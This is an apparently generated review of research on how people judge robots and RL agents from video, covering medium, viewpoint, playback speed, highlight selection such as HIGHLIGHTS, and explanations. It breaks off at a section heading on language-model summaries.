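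Two media count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between their average ratings lies within the range of differences too small to matter, which takes a lot of data. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of one point, and 40 people see a robot live and 40 see it on video, the group size in the experiment by Tsoi and colleagues. Even if the two averages were identical, the interval would run from about −0.44 to 0.44. A true difference of 0.4 points would go undetected more than half the time. If a quarter of a point matters, each group needs at least 123 people, even if the averages are exactly equal. Few experiments with physical robots are close to that size.

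More fundamentally, an average can hide effects that cancel out. In a study by Tsoi and colleagues, watching the real robot on video raised its competence rating by 0.4 points in one task and lowered it by 0.3 in the other. The average of the two is 0.05, which looks like no effect. The pooled studies probably contain many cases like this. Esterwood and colleagues estimate that between 64% and 79% of the variation between results reflects something other than chance. For social presence, the correlations in individual studies have a standard deviation of about 0.35. Someone planning a new experiment can't assume that the effect for their robot will be close to the average.

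Nobody has explained this variation. Separating screens from virtual reality didn't account for it in human-likeness or social presence. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* also tested the field of application, the person's role and the type of measurement, but none of these did either. *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* considers other possible causes, including the participants' age and whether the robot is collecting information, coaching or answering questions.

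Esterwood and colleagues discuss an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, which found that physical robots had an advantage on objective measures but not on people's own ratings. The book-moving experiment and the robot at the door fit that pattern. Esterwood and colleagues didn't find it for engagement, but they had only five studies with objective measures, and the interval, from −0.61 to 0.26, is too wide to count against the pattern.

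### Questions that carry over

Video works best as a substitute for a live robot when the behaviors being compared are clearly different and the people judging them would mostly just watch in person too. Examples include comparing directions of approach, or comparing a robot that asks for help with one that stands still. In these cases, the behaviors usually keep the same ranking on video, even when their ratings change. Video is riskier when the ratings are close, because a small effect of the medium on one behavior's rating can reverse the ranking.

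Judgments of a robot's usefulness may also be similar online and in person. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares an online study with a later physical one, in which people handled wires and checked a lamp while following spoken repair instructions. Participants found the help about equally useful in both studies (4.21 online and 4.60 in person, p = .37) and understood it equally well. But the physical robot scored lower on trust and competence (4.87, compared with 5.74 online) and on social presence (4.09, compared with 5.55). The embodiment hypothesis predicts the opposite. Struggling with real wires may have made people less impressed with the robot, although the two studies also used different participants.

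Video is least reliable for predicting how many people will do something, how much effort it will take them or how well they will cope in a noisy place, because these depend on what else is happening around them, and a video leaves most of that out. The evidence on trust is mixed. Dallas and colleagues describe one earlier experiment that found no significant difference in trust between virtual and real robots, and another in which people showed less trust in the virtual robot at first but trusted it as much as the real one once they got used to it, a change that a single short clip would miss.

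Hauser and colleagues recommend designing the live experiment first, even if nobody ever runs it, and then making a video that matches it as closely as possible. Researchers can then use the video results to decide which live comparisons are worth running. For their own study, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 22 people would be enough to detect a difference between the silent robot and the one that turned and spoke, but that comparing speech alone with body language alone would take 6,902.

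The manager of the building with the corridor robot could similarly show a few hundred people videos of an early swerve, a late swerve and a swerve with a spoken warning, and drop whichever does worst. But she needs to put the robot in the corridor and count how many visitors step aside for it before she gives the tenants a number.

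## How viewpoint and playback speed change what viewers infer

Designers often watch their robots from above, in simulations that look like a moving floor plan, and people who publish robot videos often speed them up. Both choices are convenient, but they can change what viewers think of the robot.

### The view from above

In the virtual reality experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the near view made the robot seem more disturbing than the overhead view did (p = .036), but not significantly less sociable (p = .21). Those results combine three robot behaviors: changing lane late, changing lane early, and changing lane early with a nod at the participant. The table gives the average ratings out of 7, including those from the position of the farthest pedestrian, about 2.5 meters from the robot.

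| Behavior | Sociable: overhead | Sociable: near | Sociable: far | Disturbing: overhead | Disturbing: near | Disturbing: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late lane change | 3.90 | 3.15 | 3.96 | 2.39 | 2.80 | 2.29 |
| Early lane change | 3.99 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 2.31 | 2.51 | 1.92 |
| Early lane change and nod | 3.99 | 4.48 | 4.71 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 2.47 |

Averaged over the three behaviors, viewers rated the robot's disturbance at 2.26 when watching from overhead and 2.74 when watching from the near position. Ratings from the far position were about the same as from overhead, so an overhead view mainly misrepresents the experience of the people closest to the robot.

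Sociability ratings differed by an average of only 0.25 points between the near and overhead views, but this is less reassuring than it looks because differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Without the nod, people rated the robot 0.75 points less sociable from near than from overhead on one path and 0.49 points less on the other. With the nod, they rated it 0.49 points more sociable from near. Agrawal and colleagues don't report a separate test for the paths without the nod, so ordinary driving may well seem less sociable up close.

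The nod made the robot seem about a point more sociable to the nearest pedestrian (p = .02) but made no difference from overhead, presumably because a nod is hard to see from there. A designer who relied on the overhead view would have had no reason to keep it. However, the robot also slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding, which may explain some of the improvement, and the nod didn't make the robot any less disturbing.

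Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sociability measured from overhead isn't valid for people on the ground, but their data support only the narrower claim that overhead ratings understate how disturbing a close pass is. The early lane change scored better than the late one from both the overhead and near views, so the data don't show that a designer using the overhead view would choose the wrong path. Both paths passed people at the same distance, so the experiment didn't test whether overhead viewers would accept a path that goes too close. The near view was itself a simulation, so a live robot might disturb people more or less than this one did.

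Leaving someone out of the frame can affect viewers' judgments as much as the camera's height does. The best-known evidence comes from filmed confessions. The psychologist G. Daniel Lassiter and his colleagues showed people the same mock interrogation from different angles, and viewers judged the confession more voluntary when the camera showed only the suspect than when it showed both the suspect and the interrogator. Lassiter proposed that people tend to see whoever stands out in the picture as the cause of what happens. By the same logic, a clip that follows only the corridor robot might lead viewers to blame it for a near miss that the woman partly caused, but this extrapolates from people to robots.

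Viewers can make some judgments from more than one camera angle. For *In Good Company?* (2015), Lehmann, Saez-Pons and colleagues filmed a robot watching someone arrange flowers. The robot either turned to follow the person's actions, turned the opposite way, or kept still. In small pilot studies, viewers could tell these behaviors apart both from the side and from over the person's shoulder. The team chose the over-the-shoulder angle because it hid the person's age, gender and ethnic background, which might have affected how people rated the robot.

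### Slow motion and intent

Slow motion can make a harmful act look more deliberate. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion saw more intent than those who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt the person on screen had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

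The researchers also simulated 1,000 juries of 12 people for each speed. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports that 39 juries would have started out unanimous for conviction after watching at normal speed, compared with 150 after watching in slow motion. The difference between individual viewers was smaller, but it grows when all 12 have to agree. If each jury is a random draw, about 76% of viewers were ready to convict after watching at normal speed and about 85% after watching in slow motion.

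Viewers may misjudge how much the video has been slowed. As *Time and video speed perception* explains, an event's real duration is the length of the clip multiplied by the playback speed. A foul that takes 12 seconds at quarter speed lasted 3 seconds in real time, but a viewer who thinks the clip is at half speed will conclude it lasted 6. If this mistake is why the foul looks deliberate, telling viewers the playback speed should solve the problem.

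In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) showed people basketball fouls at full, half and quarter speed. Their main sample was 40 people, and one group saw the playback speed in the corner of the screen. The label may have helped that group judge how long the fouls took, and they gave lower ratings of intent overall, but their ratings still rose as the video slowed down. Either misjudging the duration isn't the main cause of the bias, or people can know that a player had no time to think and still feel that he did. The second explanation fits what Converse and colleagues found.

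Playback speed also affects experts, though less consistently. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) asked 88 elite soccer referees to judge 60 tackles, half at normal speed and half at quarter speed. The referees gave harsher penalties in slow motion. For a typical tackle that an expert panel thought deserved a yellow card, the team's statistical model implies that the chance of a red card rose from about 6% to 13%. Slow motion didn't significantly improve the referees' accuracy. They agreed with the panel 63% of the time in slow motion, compared with 61% at normal speed.

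A similar experiment found no such bias. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, showed 60 incidents to 80 elite English officials. The officials called the contact deliberate 53.8% of the time in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a difference that wasn't significant. Slow motion did make incidents that had earned a yellow card look less serious and those that had earned a red card look more serious. The camera's distance made no significant difference either.

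Differences in clip design may explain some of the disagreement. Spitz and colleagues showed the same action at both speeds, so referees had four times as long to study it in slow motion. Mather and Breivik made every clip six seconds long, so officials saw more of the build-up at normal speed. Mather and Breivik also pointed out that the original football experiment showed a single tackle to viewers with no special expertise.

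Later experiments have used more varied footage. The most recent paper is *The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (2026), with 380 people across four experiments. It reports that people saw more intent in slower videos, both of real sport and of animated stick figures committing fouls and assaults. The bias therefore seems real for ordinary viewers, but experienced officials may be able to resist it in some conditions.

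### From people to machines

People readily see intentions in things that have none. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a silent film of moving geometric shapes, and viewers described the shapes as if they had personalities, desires and emotions. Viewers very likely do the same with robots. But this doesn't mean that slow motion makes a robot's actions look more deliberate, and the most direct evidence suggests that it doesn't.

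In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) showed 63 students films of robots, moving shapes and plastic action figures. Each film played at a slow, medium or fast speed, and the medium speed was chosen to match the rhythm of human walking. The students rated how intentional, thoughtful, conscious and intelligent each figure seemed, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score. The figures scored highest at the medium speed, so slowing the film down made them seem to have less of a mind.

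This result may be compatible with the slow-motion bias. Viewers already assume that a man with a gun can think, so slow motion only changes how much time he seems to have had to do so. With a robot, viewers first have to decide whether it is thinking at all, and very slow movement can look lifeless. The slow films were also extremely slow, at 7% to 45% of the medium speed. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) offers a simpler explanation for the preference for a human pace: people generally think better of others who move at an average speed. If that also applies to robots, playback speed could affect almost any favorable rating.

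Speed also matters less when the behavior strongly suggests a mind. In *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality*, Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) asked people to describe animations of two stick figures. When the figures moved at random or did something simple, such as chasing each other, people described less intention if the animation ran faster. When one figure seemed to trick or tease the other, speed made no significant difference.

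Research on people is therefore a good guide to whether viewers will see intentions in a machine, but not to how playback speed will change those impressions. A robot's computer may also be able to compare thousands of paths in half a second, while a soccer player can do very little planning for a tackle in that time. So the time the corridor robot took to swerve is weak evidence of how much planning went into it, at any playback speed.

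### Sped-up robots

Robot footage is more likely to be sped up than slowed down, since robots are often slow and viewers lose patience. Knowing how people interpret a robot that really does move faster helps predict the effect of speeding up the footage. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2018), 40 people recruited online judged a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm always followed the same path, but moved quickly or slowly, with or without a pause.

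When the arm moved faster, people thought it was more confident (p = .001) and that the cup was lighter, but they didn't think the arm was significantly more competent. Pausing had a stronger effect, making the arm seem much less confident and competent. In a second experiment, changing speed partway through also made the arm seem less competent, though people preferred slowing down to the other patterns, perhaps because the arm looked like it was preparing to hand over the cup.

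Zhou and colleagues explain the effect on confidence by assuming that viewers work backwards from the robot's timing. A robot that is unsure of its surroundings has a reason to move slowly, because this gives it longer to look around. In their model, viewers expect the robot to choose a timing with a low cost:

$$C = kT + \frac{1}{\tau_f}$$

Here $T$ is how long the movement takes, $k$ is how much weight the robot gives to saving time, and $\tau_f$ is how precise its information is by the end. A robot that starts with good information gains little from going slowly, so a fast movement suggests that it was confident from the beginning. The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average confidence ratings across eight timings, although its settings were fitted to those ratings. Fitting the model to random data gave an average correlation of only 0.3.

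Playing a video at double speed halves the apparent $T$, so viewers who believe the footage is in real time should judge the robot to be more confident than they would at normal speed. This is an inference from Zhou and colleagues' work, which changed the arm's movements rather than the playback speed. But the two look almost identical on a screen, unless something else in the picture, such as a person walking past, reveals the editing.

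Sped-up footage may also make a robot look more competent, mainly by hiding its hesitations. At 20 times normal speed, the corridor robot's ten-second stop at the wrong door lasts half a second, which a viewer could easily miss.

The closest direct test comes from surgery. In *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill*, Kelly, Heller and colleagues (2020) played one-minute clips of 56 robot-assisted operations at five speeds, from 0.4 to 3.6 times normal. Forty online raters scored each version. A human surgeon controls the instruments in these operations, so the raters were judging a person's skill from the movements of a machine.

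Playing the videos at the fastest speed instead of the slowest raised the average score by about 0.6 points for surgeons who had previously received high ratings and 1.1 points for those with lower ratings. These increases are small on a scale from 5 to 25, but most surgeons in the full collection had scored between 20 and 22. Scores for other skills, including how gently the surgeon handled tissue, rose by about as much as scores for efficiency, which might reasonably seem higher in a faster video. According to Kelly and colleagues, faster playback also raised the ratings of the more skilled surgeons in *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Surgeon Technical Skill Perception*, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers that used training exercises instead of real operations.

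At the fastest speed, the two groups of surgeons looked almost equally skilled. Kelly and colleagues suspect that speeding up the video hid the weaker group's small mistakes. Playing videos of two robots at the same high speed therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison. If the speed hides more of the clumsier robot's mistakes, the two will look closer in skill than they are.

*Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos* (2020) recommends stating the playback speed on screen. It also describes a video of drones building a bridge, which plays at normal speed at the start and end and at 20 times normal in between. Including real-time footage is probably more useful than labeling the speed, because slow motion raised ratings of intent in basketball even when it was labeled, while seeing both speeds reduced the bias in the experiments by Converse and colleagues. Neither result concerns a robot's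 competence.

Soccer's rule-making body advises video referees to use slow motion for facts, such as where contact occurred, and normal speed to judge how intense a foul was. Someone reviewing the corridor robot's near miss could likewise use slow motion to check whether the robot touched the woman, and footage shot from her position and played at normal speed to judge how alarming it was.

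## Whether selected highlights show an agent better than ordinary footage

Someone has to decide which moments of an agent's behavior to show before camera angle and playback speed can change how those moments look. The best-known method for choosing them is HIGHLIGHTS, by Amir and Amir. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses it to illustrate policy summaries, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline for testing text summaries.

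### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and scores each situation by how much depends on what the agent does there. This score, called importance, is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in the situation:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The importance is close to zero if every action leads to about the same total reward, and high if a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

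The summary holds a fixed number of clips. Once it is full, the algorithm adds a new situation only if it is more important than the least important one in the summary, which it replaces. The algorithm also includes footage from before and after each chosen moment, because an action is hard to interpret without context. In the experiments by Amir and Amir, each summary had five clips of 40 steps, each ending ten steps after the important moment. After choosing a moment, the algorithm skipped the next 50 steps so that one narrow escape couldn't fill several clips.

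Suppose the corridor robot meets the four situations below, in this order, on separate trips. The Q-values are invented and use the same rewards as before. They are the robot's own estimates, and it hasn't learned that glass is solid.

| Situation | Highest Q-value | Lowest Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed glass door ahead | Drive on: 7.8 | Take another route: 7.5 | 0.3 |
| Woman three meters away | Swerve: 7.5 | Go straight: 5.0 | 2.5 |
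| Fork in the corridor | Short way: 7.0 | Long way: 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Man pushing a cart | Swerve: 7.2 | Go straight: 3.9 | 3.3 |

If the summary has room for two clips, it first holds the clips of the glass door and the woman. The fork clip then replaces the glass door clip because its score is higher (1.5 against 0.3), and the clip of the man with the cart replaces the fork clip. Both clips in the finished summary show the robot swerving around a person.

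To avoid this repetition, Amir and Amir also made a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new situation only with the most similar one in the summary. The fork is most like the glass door, since nobody is around in either, so it takes the glass door's place. The man with the cart is most like the woman, so he takes hers. The summary is now more informative because it shows one swerve and one choice of route. But both versions drop the glass door, the only place where the robot is about to crash.

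### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested their method, HIGHLIGHTS, on three programs that played Ms. Pac-Man. The programs had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people watched summaries of two programs at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus each time they picked the better player. The summaries used clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, or the first few clips of the recording, which is roughly what people would see if they watched from the beginning until they ran out of time.

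The odds of picking the better program were about 2.4 times as high with highlights as with random clips, and about 12 times as high as with the opening clips. If 60% of people chose correctly from random clips, for example, an odds ratio of 2.4 would mean about 78% chose correctly from highlights.

The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best program with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir suspect that the best program took more risks early on, and some participants thought it was about to lose. Ordinary footage can therefore mislead people about an agent as well as give them too little information.

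The advantage over random clips was less consistent. In this first experiment, it was significant only between the programs trained for 400 and 2,000 games. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the advantage appeared for all three pairs, with an odds ratio of about 3.1 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

The diverse version did significantly better than the original only on the hardest pair, the programs trained for 200 and 400 games. People who chose correctly often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker program. Diversity can therefore help by adding a failure to the summary.

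Highlights didn't generally make people overconfident. In the second experiment, people were more accurate with highlights than with random clips but no more confident. The appearance view would predict the opposite. However, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised confidence on the easiest pair without significantly raising accuracy.

### Comparing two good agents

A buyer is more likely to be choosing between two decent agents than between a good one and a bad one. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir designed another kind of summary for comparing such agents. Their algorithm runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would have done. When the two differ, it lets the second agent act for a few steps, records what happens, then returns to where they split and continues with the first. Later the agents swap roles, because the one in control determines which situations come up.

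The summary shows the disagreements that led to the most different results. To measure the difference, the algorithm puts both agents' values on a common scale, adds them together and uses the sum to compare the situations in which the agents ended up. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, each agent may give the other's choice a very low value, but the disagreement hardly matters if the cars end up in the same place.

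Amitai and Amir had 74 people compare three agents, two at a time, playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw separate highlights of each agent struggled to identify the better one, even when it scored twice as much. Those who saw moments where the two agents disagreed did significantly better on all three pairs.

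Some people who saw the highlights thought the best agent "seems very indecisive". The researchers traced this impression to a single clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs. In a summary of only five clips, one odd moment can determine what people think of the agent.

However, the disagreement videos showed both agents on the same screen, starting from the same situation, while the highlights came as two separate videos. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from choosing better moments and how much from showing the agents side by side.

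Disagreements were also less useful for showing what the agents were like. In a second experiment, 45 people judged which of two simulated cars gave higher priority to things like speed or keeping its distance. Disagreements clearly did better in only one of the two comparisons, mostly because the highlights of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

### Good moments, bad moments and typical ones

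HIGHLIGHTS selects moments where the choice of action matters, but there are many other reasons to show a moment. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) tried several in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Their program picks out situations that are common or rare for the agent, and situations where the agent nearly always does the same thing or varies its actions. It also finds high points, which the agent values at least as much as any situation that could come next, and low points, which the agent values no more than any situation that could come next. Another kind of summary shows one continuous sequence from a low point to a high point.

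Researchers made 11 kinds of summary for three Frogger agents. One agent played well. Another saw cars from so far away that it became too cautious, and the third had such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never got across. The researchers analyzed answers from 77 people, who believed they were watching human players and rated how likely each player was to reach advanced levels and how much help each needed.

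The table shows how far people's ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' actual relative performance. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Clips shown | Error about levels reached | Error about help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| High points | 0.28 | 0.03 |
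| Low points | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |

When people watched common situations, the closest thing here to ordinary footage, they were excellent at judging which agents would reach higher levels but poor at judging which needed help. When they watched rare situations, the reverse was true. A mixture worked well for both questions. These scores have no margins of error, and each is based on only about 42 viewings, so small differences between them mean little. But the contrast between common and rare situations is large, which suggests that the right selection depends on what the viewer wants to know.

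People who saw one clip of each type were the least confident and often misjudged the agents. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused viewers. Half of the clips also showed agents in rare or uncertain situations, which may have made the agents look worse than they were.

The third agent's main difficulty was jumping onto logs, but none of the summaries made this clear, and people thought it needed about the same amount of practice everywhere. The agent avoided the river so completely that it never fell in during 2,000 test games. It is much harder to show in a clip that an agent never does something than to show it doing something badly.

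### Knowing when to take over

People can use a summary to pick the better agent, but someone who supervises an agent also needs to know when to step in. Huang and colleagues describe critical states for this purpose. One of their definitions resembles the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS but compares the best action with the average one, so a state is critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well.

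The researchers trained two policies for a simulated car, one for 10,000 rounds and one for 3,000. The policies crashed about equally often, once every 700 steps and once every 640, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, ten random ones, or a minute of continuous driving, then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations.

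People who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy than from the better one, while the other groups showed no such difference. This is good evidence for selecting what to show, because the two policies' crash rates were too similar to tell them apart. People also said they trusted the better policy more, but the difference wasn't significant.

People who saw critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy. Some of their extra trust in the worse policy was probably misplaced, since that policy failed in at least two of the situations they were asked about. The clips helped people tell the policies apart but also made both seem safer, so the result partly supports both the selection view and the appearance view.

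### Two kinds of viewers

Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation is harder than comparing two agents, and it depends more on how the viewer thinks. Lage and colleagues describe a method that Sandy Huang and colleagues proposed in 2017 for choosing examples that teach viewers an agent's objective. It assumes that viewers infer the objective from the agent's behavior, a process called inverse reinforcement learning, and selects the examples most likely to lead them to the right one.

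A clip of the corridor robot taking a 40-second detour around a crowd rules out speed as its only objective, while a clip of it crossing an empty lobby is consistent with almost any objective. The detour clip helps a viewer who thinks about the robot's goals, but gives a viewer who predicts by imitation little help in predicting what it will do at a fork. A summary that covers every common situation would help the second viewer more, but it might leave out the detour.

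Lage and colleagues first demonstrated this mismatch with computer models of the two kinds of viewer, one that inferred goals and one that imitated. In one test, the agent moved between colored squares in a grid game, and each model answered nine prediction questions. The model that inferred goals got all nine right with the summary designed for it and two with the summary designed for imitation. The imitating model got seven right with its own summary and one with the other. The researchers chose summaries and questions that showed this contrast clearly, so a mismatch may usually reduce accuracy by less.

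They then gave the same kinds of task to 147 participants. In one, people looked at bar charts of blood tests and predicted which treatment an agent would choose for a patient with a disguised disease. About 78% described some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar chart, and only one person described inferring a goal. People got 45% of the predictions right with the summary designed for imitation and 33% with the one designed for inferring goals. Guessing would have given 25%.

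In the grid game, people did about equally well with either summary, getting 38% right with one and 37% with the other, compared with 20% for guessing. Their descriptions of their approach suggested that 27% had inferred a goal and 15% had imitated. Those who described inferring a goal got 66% right, while those who described imitating got 27%. This doesn't prove that thinking about goals caused the better results, because people who are good at the task may also be quicker to spot the goal.

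Lage and colleagues suggest that people imitate more when a task is unfamiliar. If so, doctors and patients might need different summaries of a medical agent. Even with the better summary, people predicted the wrong treatment more than half the time, so someone who can use highlights to pick the better agent may still be unable to predict what it will do next.

### Choosing clips or explaining them

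Summaries can also include an explanation of each clip, which makes it harder to know whether the choice of clips or the explanation helped. Two teams separated these effects by testing random and selected clips, each with and without an explanation.

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber and colleagues (2021) asked 133people to watch clips of three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and judge the agents. Some clips had saliency maps drawn over the video. People who saw random clips without saliency maps picked the better of two agents 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, people were right 70% of the time. Selected clips also helped people identify which objects in the game mattered most to each agent.

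The saliency maps didn't significantly improve either judgment. They may have helped a little when the clips were random, where accuracy was 65% with the maps and 54% without them (p = .06). Even in the task about the agents' strategies, fewer than a third of people's explanations for their answers mentioned the maps' green marks.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, shown as bars for sources of reward such as eating pills and catching ghosts. They analyzed answers from 159 people about Pac-Man agents and 127 about simulated cars. This time, the bars helped more than the choice of clips.

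| Experiment | What people judged | Effect of selected clips | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues, Pac-Man | Which agent plays better | 54% to 70% correct (p = .014) | No significant effect |
| Huber and colleagues, Pac-Man | Which objects matter to the agent | Score of 1.5 to 2.5 (p = .008) | No significant effect |
| Septon and colleagues, Pac-Man | What the agent prioritizes | Better without bars (p = .002), no clear effect with them | Better (p < .001) |
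| Septon and colleagues, cars | What the agent prioritizes | No significant effect | Better (p = .014) |

*In the column for selected clips, the figures for Huber and colleagues compare groups that saw no saliency maps.*

The difference depends largely on the questions. When people are asked whether an agent prefers power pills or ghosts, bars labeled with the rewards for each nearly give them the answer. A saliency map shows what the agent attended to, but people still have to work out why. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may have suited the task too well. Neither experiment shows that bars would help people decide which agent plays better.

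The groups with bars also saw still images instead of videos, because the bars take time to read. Their advantage is therefore the combined effect of adding the bars and removing the movement. This probably makes the result more impressive, since they did better without the footage around each moment.

Selected clips might still help when an agent's priorities are close together. One simulated car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars with selected clips judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random clips. But the margins of error overlap, and this was one of several agents, so this is weak evidence. Septon and colleagues point out that there isn't much a car can do on their highway, so random clips may have shown most of it, which may explain why selected clips had no overall benefit with the cars.

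### Failures the agent doesn't recognize

All of these experiments involved games or simple simulations, and most of them tested whether people could judge an agent's usual skill or priorities. A buyer may care more about a rare failure. Suppose that one in every 100 clips of the corridor robot shows it driving into a glass door. The chance that ten random clips include at least one such failure is

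$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.10$$

So the buyer has a 90% chance of seeing no crashes in ten clips. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, she would need to watch 299 clips.

Highlights could do much better than this or much worse. If the robot's estimates account for the collision penalty but it sometimes misjudges a gap between two people, that situation will probably have a high importance score, and the clip is likely to be included in the summary. Highlights could do much worse in a case like the glass door. The robot estimated that driving on was worth 7.8 points, but the 20-point collision penalty brings the true value to about −12, so the true gap between the actions is almost 20. That gap would make the glass door by far the most important of the four situations, but the algorithm scores it at 0.3 because it uses the robot's estimates.

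Highlights chosen by importance can miss a second kind of failure even if the agent's estimates are perfect. Importance measures how much the choice of action matters, not how badly things are going. If a runaway cart is about to hit the robot whatever it does, all its actions have similarly low values and the importance is close to zero. The low points that Sequeira and Gervasio look for might catch this case, since they depend on the agent's estimate of how bad the situation is. They wouldn't catch the glass door, because the robot's estimate there isn't low.

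One reply from supporters of selection is that choosing diverse highlights helps. It does if the algorithm recognizes that a dangerous situation is unlike the others, as it apparently did when the weaker Pac-Man program got caught. In the corridor example, though, the algorithm selected the fork and left out the glass door because its similarity measure rated the two as alike. A better measure would have distinguished them, but the designer would need to know that glass matters.

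Comparing agents could also reveal the problem. If another robot stops at glass doors, a disagreement summary can show the moment when the two act differently. Amir and Amir similarly suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. Both ideas depend on at least one agent not sharing the mistake. Two robots trained in the same simulated building, with no glass in it, would both drive into the door.

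One could also rely on viewers to notice what is missing. Huang and colleagues tested this with the video game Pong, showing 72 people different hand-assembled sets of critical states. When a set showed the agent making a wrong move, people trusted it much less than when the set was correct. When a set left out an important situation, their stated trust didn't fall. They were slightly more willing to take control, but this could easily have been chance (p = .11). With only about 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a buyer watching ten clips of the corridor robot would notice that none of them included a glass door.

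The most dependable response is to choose some clips using information other than the agent's values. The algorithm can find rare situations just by counting how often the agent has met them, and a robot that has seldom seen a glass door may well handle it badly. The building manager could also ask for every trip on which the bump sensor went off, or have someone list the hazards in the building and film the robot at each one.

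A viewer who sees only clips of a robot's collisions will think the robot is hopeless. Sequeira and Gervasio recommend adding figures for the agent's overall performance and a short description of what the clips are meant to show. With a caption such as "Three collisions in 4,000 trips, all at glass doors," a manager would know how often the robot crashes and where to put up a barrier.

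## Whether explanations and text summaries improve accuracy or only confidence

A clip shows what an agent did but not why. Explanations should help viewers understand why, and people usually say they help. It is harder to tell whether explanations make people's judgments of the agent more accurate or only make people feel better informed. In the strategy-game experiment by Anderson and colleagues, the answer depended on how the researchers measured understanding.

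### Describing an agent and predicting it

Participants predicted which of four possible targets the agent would attack next. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. Participants saw their group's displays only after each prediction, so the displays could help only with later predictions. At the end of the two-hour session, participants described how they thought the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic facts about the agent.

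People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = .005). Across all four groups, reward bars helped (p = .01), and saliency maps may have helped a little (p = .09).

No display made people consistently better at predicting the agent, and no group improved with practice. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. On three other decisions, people with both displays did worst and people with neither did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People without displays could guess that, while some people with both tried to account for everything they had seen. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, versus 10 for the other three groups combined.

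The displays did change what people noticed. The last column below gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the display made no difference, assuming half of the participants saw each display.

| What people mentioned | Number who mentioned it | How many had seen the display | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to maximize its score | 46 | 36 (reward bars) | < .001 |
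| It considered future rewards | 13 | 9 (reward bars) | .13 |
| It expected penalties when it shouldn't have | 8 | 8 (reward bars) | .004 |
| It acted differently when it was about to die | 15 | 10 (saliency maps) | .15 |

People who saw bars of expected points said the agent wanted points, so some of the improvement in their descriptions may come from repeating what was on the screen.

The agent's mistaken prediction of penalties is better evidence that people learned something from the bars. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its allies at random, so it learned to predict penalties for harming them. It still predicted these penalties after training, when it attacked allies only if it had no choice. A video of the agent playing would barely show this, but the bars showed it directly, though only eight of the roughly 60 people who saw them pointed it out.

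The evidence for saliency maps is weaker. People who saw them seemed more likely to notice that the agent took more reckless actions when it expected to die, but a result of 10 out of 15 could easily be chance.

### Summaries written by a language model

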